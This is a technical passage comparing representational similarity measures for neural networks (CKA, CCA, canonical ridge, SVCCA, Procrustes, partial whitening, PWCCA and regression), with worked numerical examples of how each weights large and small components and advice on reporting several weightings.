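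Shuffling assumes that the examples are interchangeable. Tokens from the same passage or frames from the same film are not, so they need shuffles that keep each group together. Xiong and colleagues also object that calibration finds an empirical zero point but doesn't correct the bias from sampling examples or neurons. A calibrated score is a single number, so it can show that two layers match better than chance but not which components match.

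Xiong and colleagues prove that no exactly unbiased estimate of CKA exists. They turn to a related quantity, the squared distance between two centred Gram matrices after dividing each by its number of neurons. This distance does have an unbiased estimate. For M examples and N_X and N_Y sampled neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

(squared distance × ε) + ε²

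The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so complex images need not be harder than simple ones, but it does depend on the balance between the numbers of examples and neurons. ε is 0.10 with 10,000 images and 20 neurons from each system, and 0.03 with 100 images and 100 neurons from each. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two numbers about equal if the costs are similar.

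The bound doesn't apply to CKA, because the distance leaves out CKA's normaliser and changes when one representation is scaled up. In terms of the SVD, the distance is the sum of the squared variances of both representations minus twice the sum of λ_i μ_j M_ij. Small components hardly contribute to this distance, so even a very accurate estimate of it gives researchers little information about them.

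### Testing each component on new examples

Testing whether the small components match requires looking at them separately. The method Gauthaman and colleagues used on brains would also work for two artificial networks, with neurons in place of voxels. Researchers would find the paired patterns on some of the examples and measure their covariance on the others. They wouldn't need to present each example repeatedly, because each network gives the same activations every time.

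The same test applies to canonical correlations. In the Gaussian example, 25 pairs of weighted sums correlate perfectly on the 1,000 examples used to find them, but would have an average correlation of zero on new examples. The test needs no correction for the layers' width. A real match keeps a positive correlation on new examples however little variance it has, as long as there are enough examples to estimate its weights.

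A negative result is harder to interpret. If the covariance at rank 300 is indistinguishable from zero, the networks may share nothing there, or there may have been too few training examples to separate component 300 from its neighbours. Repeating the test with more examples helps to distinguish these explanations, because real shared components should become detectable at higher ranks as the estimates improve. The test is also linear, and Gauthaman and colleagues note that a nonlinear description of the same activity might need far fewer dimensions, in which case many small components could reflect a single curved pattern.

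A positive result doesn't show that either network uses the component. Two networks trained on the same photographs could both weakly encode image brightness without it affecting their outputs. To test whether a network uses the component, researchers have to remove it while the network is running and measure what changes, as Delisle and Tan did with the largest component.

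## Are there useful weightings between equal and proportional to variance?

Several scores use weights between equal and proportional to variance, and they avoid some of the serious failures of both. Canonical ridge gradually reduces the weight of small components, while SVCCA cuts them off. Procrustes similarity weights components by their singular values, while CKA uses the squares. But when large and small components differ in how well they match across the two representations, these scores also disagree with one another, so one still has to choose among them.

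### Fading components out with a ridge penalty

CCA puts no limit on the size of the weights c and d in its weighted sums Xc and Yd. Canonical ridge, which Vinod published in 1976, adds a penalty κ on large weights. It maximises

(Xc · Yd) / (√(|Xc|² + κ|c|²) × √(|Yd|² + κ|d|²))

As with CCA, the SVD solves the problem. Let c_i be the amount of c along the neuron direction of component i. The component adds λ_i c_i² to |Xc|² and c_i² to |c|², so the first square root contains the sum of (λ_i + κ)c_i². Substituting g_i = √(λ_i + κ) × c_i turns this into the sum of the g_i², and the weighted sum becomes

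Xc = sum over i of √(λ_i / (λ_i + κ)) × g_i u_i

This is the CCA problem again, except that each singular direction has shrunk by a factor that depends on its variance. The squared singular values of the new matrix of dot products add up to the sum of a_i b_j M_ij, where

a_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ) and b_j = μ_j / (μ_j + κ)

Kornblith and colleagues derive this sum and point out that it shrinks towards zero as κ grows, so it needs a normaliser. The general recipe divides it by √(Σ a_i²) · √(Σ b_j²). At κ = 0 every weight is 1, and the normalised score equals the mean squared CCA score, up to the constant for layers with different numbers of components. As κ grows, the weights approach λ_i/κ, the κ cancels, and the score approaches CKA.

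In between, κ acts as a soft cut-off. A component whose variance equals κ has weight ½. Components with much larger variance have weights close to 1, and those with much smaller variance have weights roughly proportional to their variance. The next table applies this to the ten-component example, where the dominant component has variance 100 and the other nine each have variance 1.

| κ | Dominant weight | Minor weight | Case A: dominant shared | Case B: minor shared | Case C: dominant swapped |
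|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (CKA) | ratio of 100 to 1 | | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |

Cases A and B both score 0.5 at a κ of about 2, and above that their order reverses. SVCCA has a similar reversal. The ridge score has no jumps, however, while changing SVCCA's cut-off by one percentage point moved case C's score from 0 to 1.

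In the layer with 1,000 components and variances of 1/i, setting κ to 0.01, the variance of component 100, gives the first component 1 per cent of the total squared weight and the first hundred components 55 per cent. CKA gives them 61 and 99.5 per cent, and SVCCA gives them 0.1 and 11 per cent.

### What κ means, and how to set it

If a linear readout is fitted to X by ridge regression with penalty κ, its prediction keeps a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the target pattern's component along u_i. If another readout is fitted to Y in the same way, the dot product of the two predictions, averaged over random targets, is proportional to the sum of a_i b_j M_ij. The normalised ridge score therefore measures how well the two regressions agree on average. This fits the account by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, in which CCA and CKA correspond to readouts with different penalties.

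κ has the units of a variance, which is a trap in practice. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies every λ_i by 100, and using five times as many examples multiplies them by about five. A fixed κ would then give a score closer to CCA although nothing about the network had changed. Setting κ to a fixed share of each layer's total variance avoids this.

Intermediate weights can give a higher score than both equal weights and CKA. For networks A and B from the first example, the equal-weight score is 0.50 and CKA is 0.672. With κ at 30 per cent of each network's total variance, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 and the score is 0.684. Moving weight to the large components reduces the penalty for the indoor–outdoor pattern that B lacks, but it also reduces the credit for the part of the cat–dog pattern in B's small component. Past a certain point, the second effect is larger and the score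 falls.

The score depends on the normaliser as well as the weights. Kornblith and colleagues also consider dividing by the sum of a_i b_i, with both sets of weights sorted from large to small. This is the highest total that layers with these variances could reach, so two layers with the same directions in the same order always score 1. With the general normaliser, differences in variance lower the score. For the earlier pair of layers, with variances of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 along the same directions, the same weights at infinite κ give 1 when divided by this sum and 0.78 with the general normaliser, which is the CKA score.

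### Procrustes similarity

Procrustes similarity starts from a different question, which is how closely one can match Y by rotating X. (Reflections count as rotations here.) For any rotation Q, the squared error is

|Y − XQ|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2 × trace(YᵀXQ)

where |X|² is the sum of all squared activations. Only the last term depends on Q. If XᵀY has the SVD PDRᵀ, the best rotation is PRᵀ, and the trace is then the sum of the singular values in D. Dividing this sum by the sizes of the two layers gives the normalised form:

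Procrustes similarity = (sum of singular values of XᵀY) / (|X| × |Y|)

Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values of XᵀY and divides by the total variance, which is 109 in all three cases. CKA's numerator adds up the squares of these singular values, so the largest shared pattern counts for much more. In case A, XᵀY has one nonzero singular value, 100, so the Procrustes similarity is 100/109, or 0.92. In case B it has nine, each equal to 1, which gives 9/109, or 0.08. In case C it has eight equal to 1 and two equal to 10, because each of those two pairs a singular value of 10 in one representation with one of 1 in the other. This gives 28/109, or 0.26.

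Those are also the ridge scores at κ = 10. The dominant and minor singular values are 10 and 1, and κ = 10 gives ridge weights in the same ratio, 0.91 to 0.09. In a layer with only two distinct variances, the ratios match when κ is the square root of the variances' product. For the scores to match, every overlap must also be 0 or 1, as here, because Procrustes similarity uses correlations and ridge uses squared correlations. If each component of X had a correlation of 0.6 with its counterpart in Y and 0 with every other component, Procrustes similarity would be 0.6 and the ridge score would be 0.36 for every κ.

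For the same reason, Procrustes similarity is higher than CKA for unrelated data. If two unrelated layers each have 100 independent neurons with equal variance and are measured on 10,000 examples, random-matrix theory gives a Procrustes similarity of about 0.85 × √(100/10,000), or 0.085, while CKA is about 0.01.

Ding and colleagues use the squared Procrustes distance, which is |X|² + |Y|² minus twice the sum of singular values. If two layers have the same singular directions in the same order, with singular values s_i and t_i, this distance is the sum of (s_i − t_i)², while CCA would give the layers a similarity of 1. Suppose one such layer has variances in the ratio 9 to 1, the other has equal variances, and each is scaled to total variance 1. The squared distance is then 0.21, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.89, between CKA's 0.78 and CCA's 1. Procrustes was also close to the best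 measure in each of the accuracy comparisons by Ding and colleagues.

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show how to compute Procrustes similarity from the two Gram matrices alone, without finding a rotation. This similarity equals the normalised Bures similarity, which quantum physicists call the fidelity between two states. Like CKA, it therefore compares how two layers arrange the examples and works for layers of different widths. But they describe its relationship to CKA as rather loose and don't expect the two to be interchangeable in practice.

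### Partial whitening

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, connect CCA to Procrustes with a single parameter α. They multiply a centred representation by

αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

and then apply Procrustes. The second term alone would whiten the representation. In terms of components, the operation replaces each singular value s_i with αs_i + (1 − α). At α = 1 nothing changes and the result is ordinary Procrustes similarity. At α = 0 all singular values become 1, and the result is the plain mean of the canonical correlations for layers of equal size. Halfway, the ten-component example has singular values of 5.5 and 1, and cases A, B and C score 0.77, 0.23 and 0.48.

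Williams and colleagues describe the intermediate values as ridge-regularised canonical correlations, but the weights differ in shape from those of canonical ridge. Canonical ridge caps the weights of large components and lets those of small ones approach zero, whereas partial whitening keeps the weights of small components above a minimum. With α = ½, a component with a singular value of 0.001 still gets a weight of 0.5, so a layer with hundreds of such components can have a score that depends heavily on them. Canonical ridge is safer if the smallest components are likely to be noise. α depends on units and sample size in the same way as κ.

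The method is mainly meant to produce a true distance. A collection of networks is easier to cluster if distances obey the triangle inequality, so that two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. Williams and colleagues show that the angle whose cosine is the similarity obeys this inequality for every α, whereas one minus the similarity does not. Using one minus the Procrustes similarity, they found violations for 17 of the 1,128 pairs among 48 mouse brain regions, and for about 10 per cent of sampled pairs in the first layers of image networks.

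Taking the angle leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged but stretches the scale near 1. Cloos and colleagues convert the angle back to a score from 0 to 1, on which a Procrustes similarity of 0.99 becomes 0.91. "Procrustes" in a paper may refer to either score.

Weights closer to equal also require more data. In convolutional networks, Williams and colleagues found that measures allowing more flexible alignments, such as any linear map, needed more examples to give stable values than measures allowing only rotations.

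### Weighting only one of the two layers

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations instead of a plain one. It weights each canonical pattern in X by the sum of the absolute values of its dot products with every neuron of X. Patterns that account for more of X's activity therefore get more weight, regardless of Y's variances.

Networks A and B have a canonical correlation of 1 for the cat–dog pattern and 0 for the other pair of patterns. In network A, the cat–dog pattern has dot products of 24 and 18 with the two neurons, and the indoor–outdoor pattern has −6 and 8. Adding the absolute values gives weights of 42 and 14, so PWCCA is 42/56, or 0.75. The weights from network B are 114 and 98, so PWCCA is 114/212, or 0.54.

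Kornblith and colleagues show that if one squares both the dot products and the correlations, PWCCA turns into linear regression. The score is then the share of X's variance that a linear map from Y can explain:

R² = (sum over i and j of λ_i M_ij) / (sum of λ_i)

Regression sets a_i = λ_i and b_j = 1 in the general recipe, so it weights X's components by variance and Y's equally. The score is 0.90 for predicting A from B and 0.61 for predicting B from A. Regression is also a limit of canonical ridge, with no penalty on Y's weights, an infinite penalty on X's, and the normaliser that sorts both sets of weights.

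Unlike regression, PWCCA gives a score that depends on how the network distributes its patterns over individual neurons. It computes its weights by adding up absolute values over neurons, so rotating a layer can change them.

The ten-component example shows how one-sided and two-sided weighting differ. Regression and Procrustes give the same scores in cases A and B, 0.92 and 0.08. In case C, regression gives 1.00 and Procrustes gives 0.26, because Y contains all of X's patterns and regression ignores how large they are in Y. Regression directly tests whether Y contains the main patterns of X. It is less suitable as a symmetric measure of similarity, and averaging the two directions hides which layer is missing patterns that the other has.

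### Truncating before CKA

One can also combine SVCCA's cut-off with CKA's weights. *Geometric Stability* counts how many components each layer needs to explain 99 per cent of its variance, keeps the smaller number of components in both layers, and computes CKA on those. Each component it keeps has weight λ_i, and the rest have weight 0.

Truncation barely changes CKA in most cases, because CKA already gives the dropped components almost no weight. In the ten-component example, case A stays at 0.999 and case B goes from 0.0009 to 0.0008. *Geometric Stability* compares a synthetic representation whose singular values fall as 1/i with a copy that lacks the largest component. It reports a CKA of 0.273, a truncated CKA of 0.274 and a Procrustes score of 0.389. The normalised Procrustes form above would give about 0.62. The reported score is close to the square of 0.62, which is the result of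 fitting a scale as well as a rotation and subtracting the remaining error from 1.

Truncation has a larger effect when one layer has a very dominant component. If that component holds 99 per cent of the variance, the rule keeps one component in each layer, even if the other layer has hundreds of similar size. The score is then just the overlap between those two components. This may explain a surprising result in the same paper, which tested whether similarity correlates with stability, the degree to which random halves of the neurons arrange the examples alike. Across 127 modified representations from four language models, the rank correlation was weak with all three scores but differed in sign: −0.01 with CKA, −0.22 with truncated CKA and +0.28 with Procrustes.

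### Does a high score on one measure guarantee a high score on another?

Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes match and a good linear regression fit. The two results are compatible because "high" means different things in them and they make different assumptions about the spectrum.

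The theorem bounds the error that remains after the best rotation of X and a fixed rescaling. Expressed as a share of Y's total variance, the squared error is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA) / participation ratio of Y)

where r is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling. The proof assumes that Y has at least as many neurons as X. In case A, r is 18, since each layer has nine minor directions that the other lacks, and the participation ratio is 1.19. The bound is 0.165, and the actual error is exactly that, 18/109. So a CKA of 0.999 is compatible with a mismatch in a sixth of the variance.

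The guarantee weakens as the number of components grows. Suppose two layers share a component of variance 100 and each also has 10,000 unshared components of variance 0.01. Their CKA is 0.9999, but their Procrustes similarity is only 0.50, because half of each layer's variance is in the unshared components. For two layers with 1,000 components and the 1/i spectrum, r can be as large as 2,000, and the bound rules out nothing unless CKA exceeds about 0.99. *Contravariance Theory* gets a faster rate, with the squared error proportional to 1 − CKA, by assuming that the rank is fixed and that no nonzero eigenvalue of the Gram matrices is close to zero. Trained layers with long tails of tiny components don't fit that assumption well.

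The guarantee for regression holds because a rotation with a rescaling is one of the linear maps that regression can fit. The converse is false, since regression can be perfect while CKA is close to zero, as in the example with duplicated neurons.

Cloos and colleagues based their finding on a search and did not prove it. For the frontal eye field data, they optimised towards a grid of target values for the two scores and recorded which pairs of values they reached. Pairs they did not reach may still be possible, and another reference dataset could give a different region of reachable pairs.

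CKA can be low even when Procrustes similarity is high. Suppose X has 100 components with variance 1, and Y has the same 100 plus an unrelated one with variance 20. Procrustes similarity is √(100/120), or 0.91, but CKA is only 0.45. The extra component holds a sixth of Y's variance, but CKA squares the variances, so it counts four times as much as the other hundred together. If X had a participation ratio (effective number of dimensions) of 5, an extra component with a fifth of X's total variance would bring both scores to 0.91. High Procrustes similarity therefore implies high CKA only when X has few effective dimensions or the Procrustes score is extremely close to 1.

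### Does a tunable weight make similarity ambiguous?

Kornblith and colleagues derived the ridge family but advised against it for exploratory work. Choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, and the resulting score would depend on the number of examples. They also argue that the best κ for mapping one network to another on new data isn't necessarily right for measuring similarity, and that regularisation makes "similarity" more ambiguous.

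This ambiguity remains even if κ is left out of the formula, because every score still weights the components in some way. CKA corresponds to an infinite κ and CCA to a κ of zero, while SVCCA replaces κ with a 99 per cent cut-off that has no special justification. Kornblith and colleagues themselves say that other weightings may be more appropriate in some settings. With an explicit κ, readers can at least see how small components are weighted.

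Part of the objection remains, because a researcher can choose κ after seeing the results and, in case A, obtain any score from 0.10 to 0.999. A fixed convention such as CKA prevents this and makes papers easier to compare. An explicit κ is easiest to defend when the research question determines its value. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether two layers would support the same ridge classifiers can use the penalty used to train those classifiers. Without such a reason, it is better to report the score over a range of κ.

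### Reporting more than one weighting

The overlap table shows where two layers match, regardless of how components are weighted. Each row sum is the share of one component of X that Y contains, from 0 to 1. Plotting these sums against rank gives 1 followed by nine zeros in case A, and 0 followed by nine ones in case B.

In case C all the row sums are 1, which is correct, but they don't show the difference in scale. A second curve can show that difference by counting only the overlap with components of Y that have a similar share of the variance. In case C this curve starts at 0, because X's dominant pattern is a minor one in Y. The Gram matrix test by Kornblith and colleagues gives a similar plot. They consider the plot less convenient than a single number but a more complete picture of what CKA measures.

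Row sums need a chance baseline, just as the scores do. For unrelated layers, each row sum is about k_Y/(n − 1) at every rank, where k_Y is the number of Y's components. Averaging over groups of neighbouring ranks also helps, because small components mix.

The same table provides scores for a whole range of weights with almost no extra computation, because after the two SVDs each score is a weighted sum. Useful values of κ are zero, infinity, and the variances of, say, the 1st, 10th and 100th components. SVCCA at cut-offs of 90, 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent gives a second curve. If both curves are flat, the conclusion doesn't depend on the weights. If the ridge score rises with κ, as in case A, the large components match better than the small ones.

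A curve can fall either because the large components don't match, as in case B, or because they match components of a different size, as in case C. Linear regression distinguishes the two, scoring 0.08 in case B and 1.00 in case C. The chance level also falls along the ridge curve, so each point needs its own baseline. For two unrelated layers with the 1/i spectrum and 10,000 examples, the chance level is about 0.06 at κ = 0.01 and 0.003 for CKA.

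Even two scores are more informative than one. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) reports CKA alongside Procrustes similarity for models that represent scientific articles as vectors. It corrects CKA for the limited number of examples without building the n-by-n tables, by replacing the numerator with

S − nR/(n − 2) + T_X T_Y / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

and making the same change in the normaliser. S is the usual numerator. T_X and T_Y are the total variances, and R multiplies the squared lengths of each article's two vectors and adds up the products. The Procrustes formula has no such correction, so part of any gap between the two numbers can come from chance matches, which a shuffled baseline for both would reveal.
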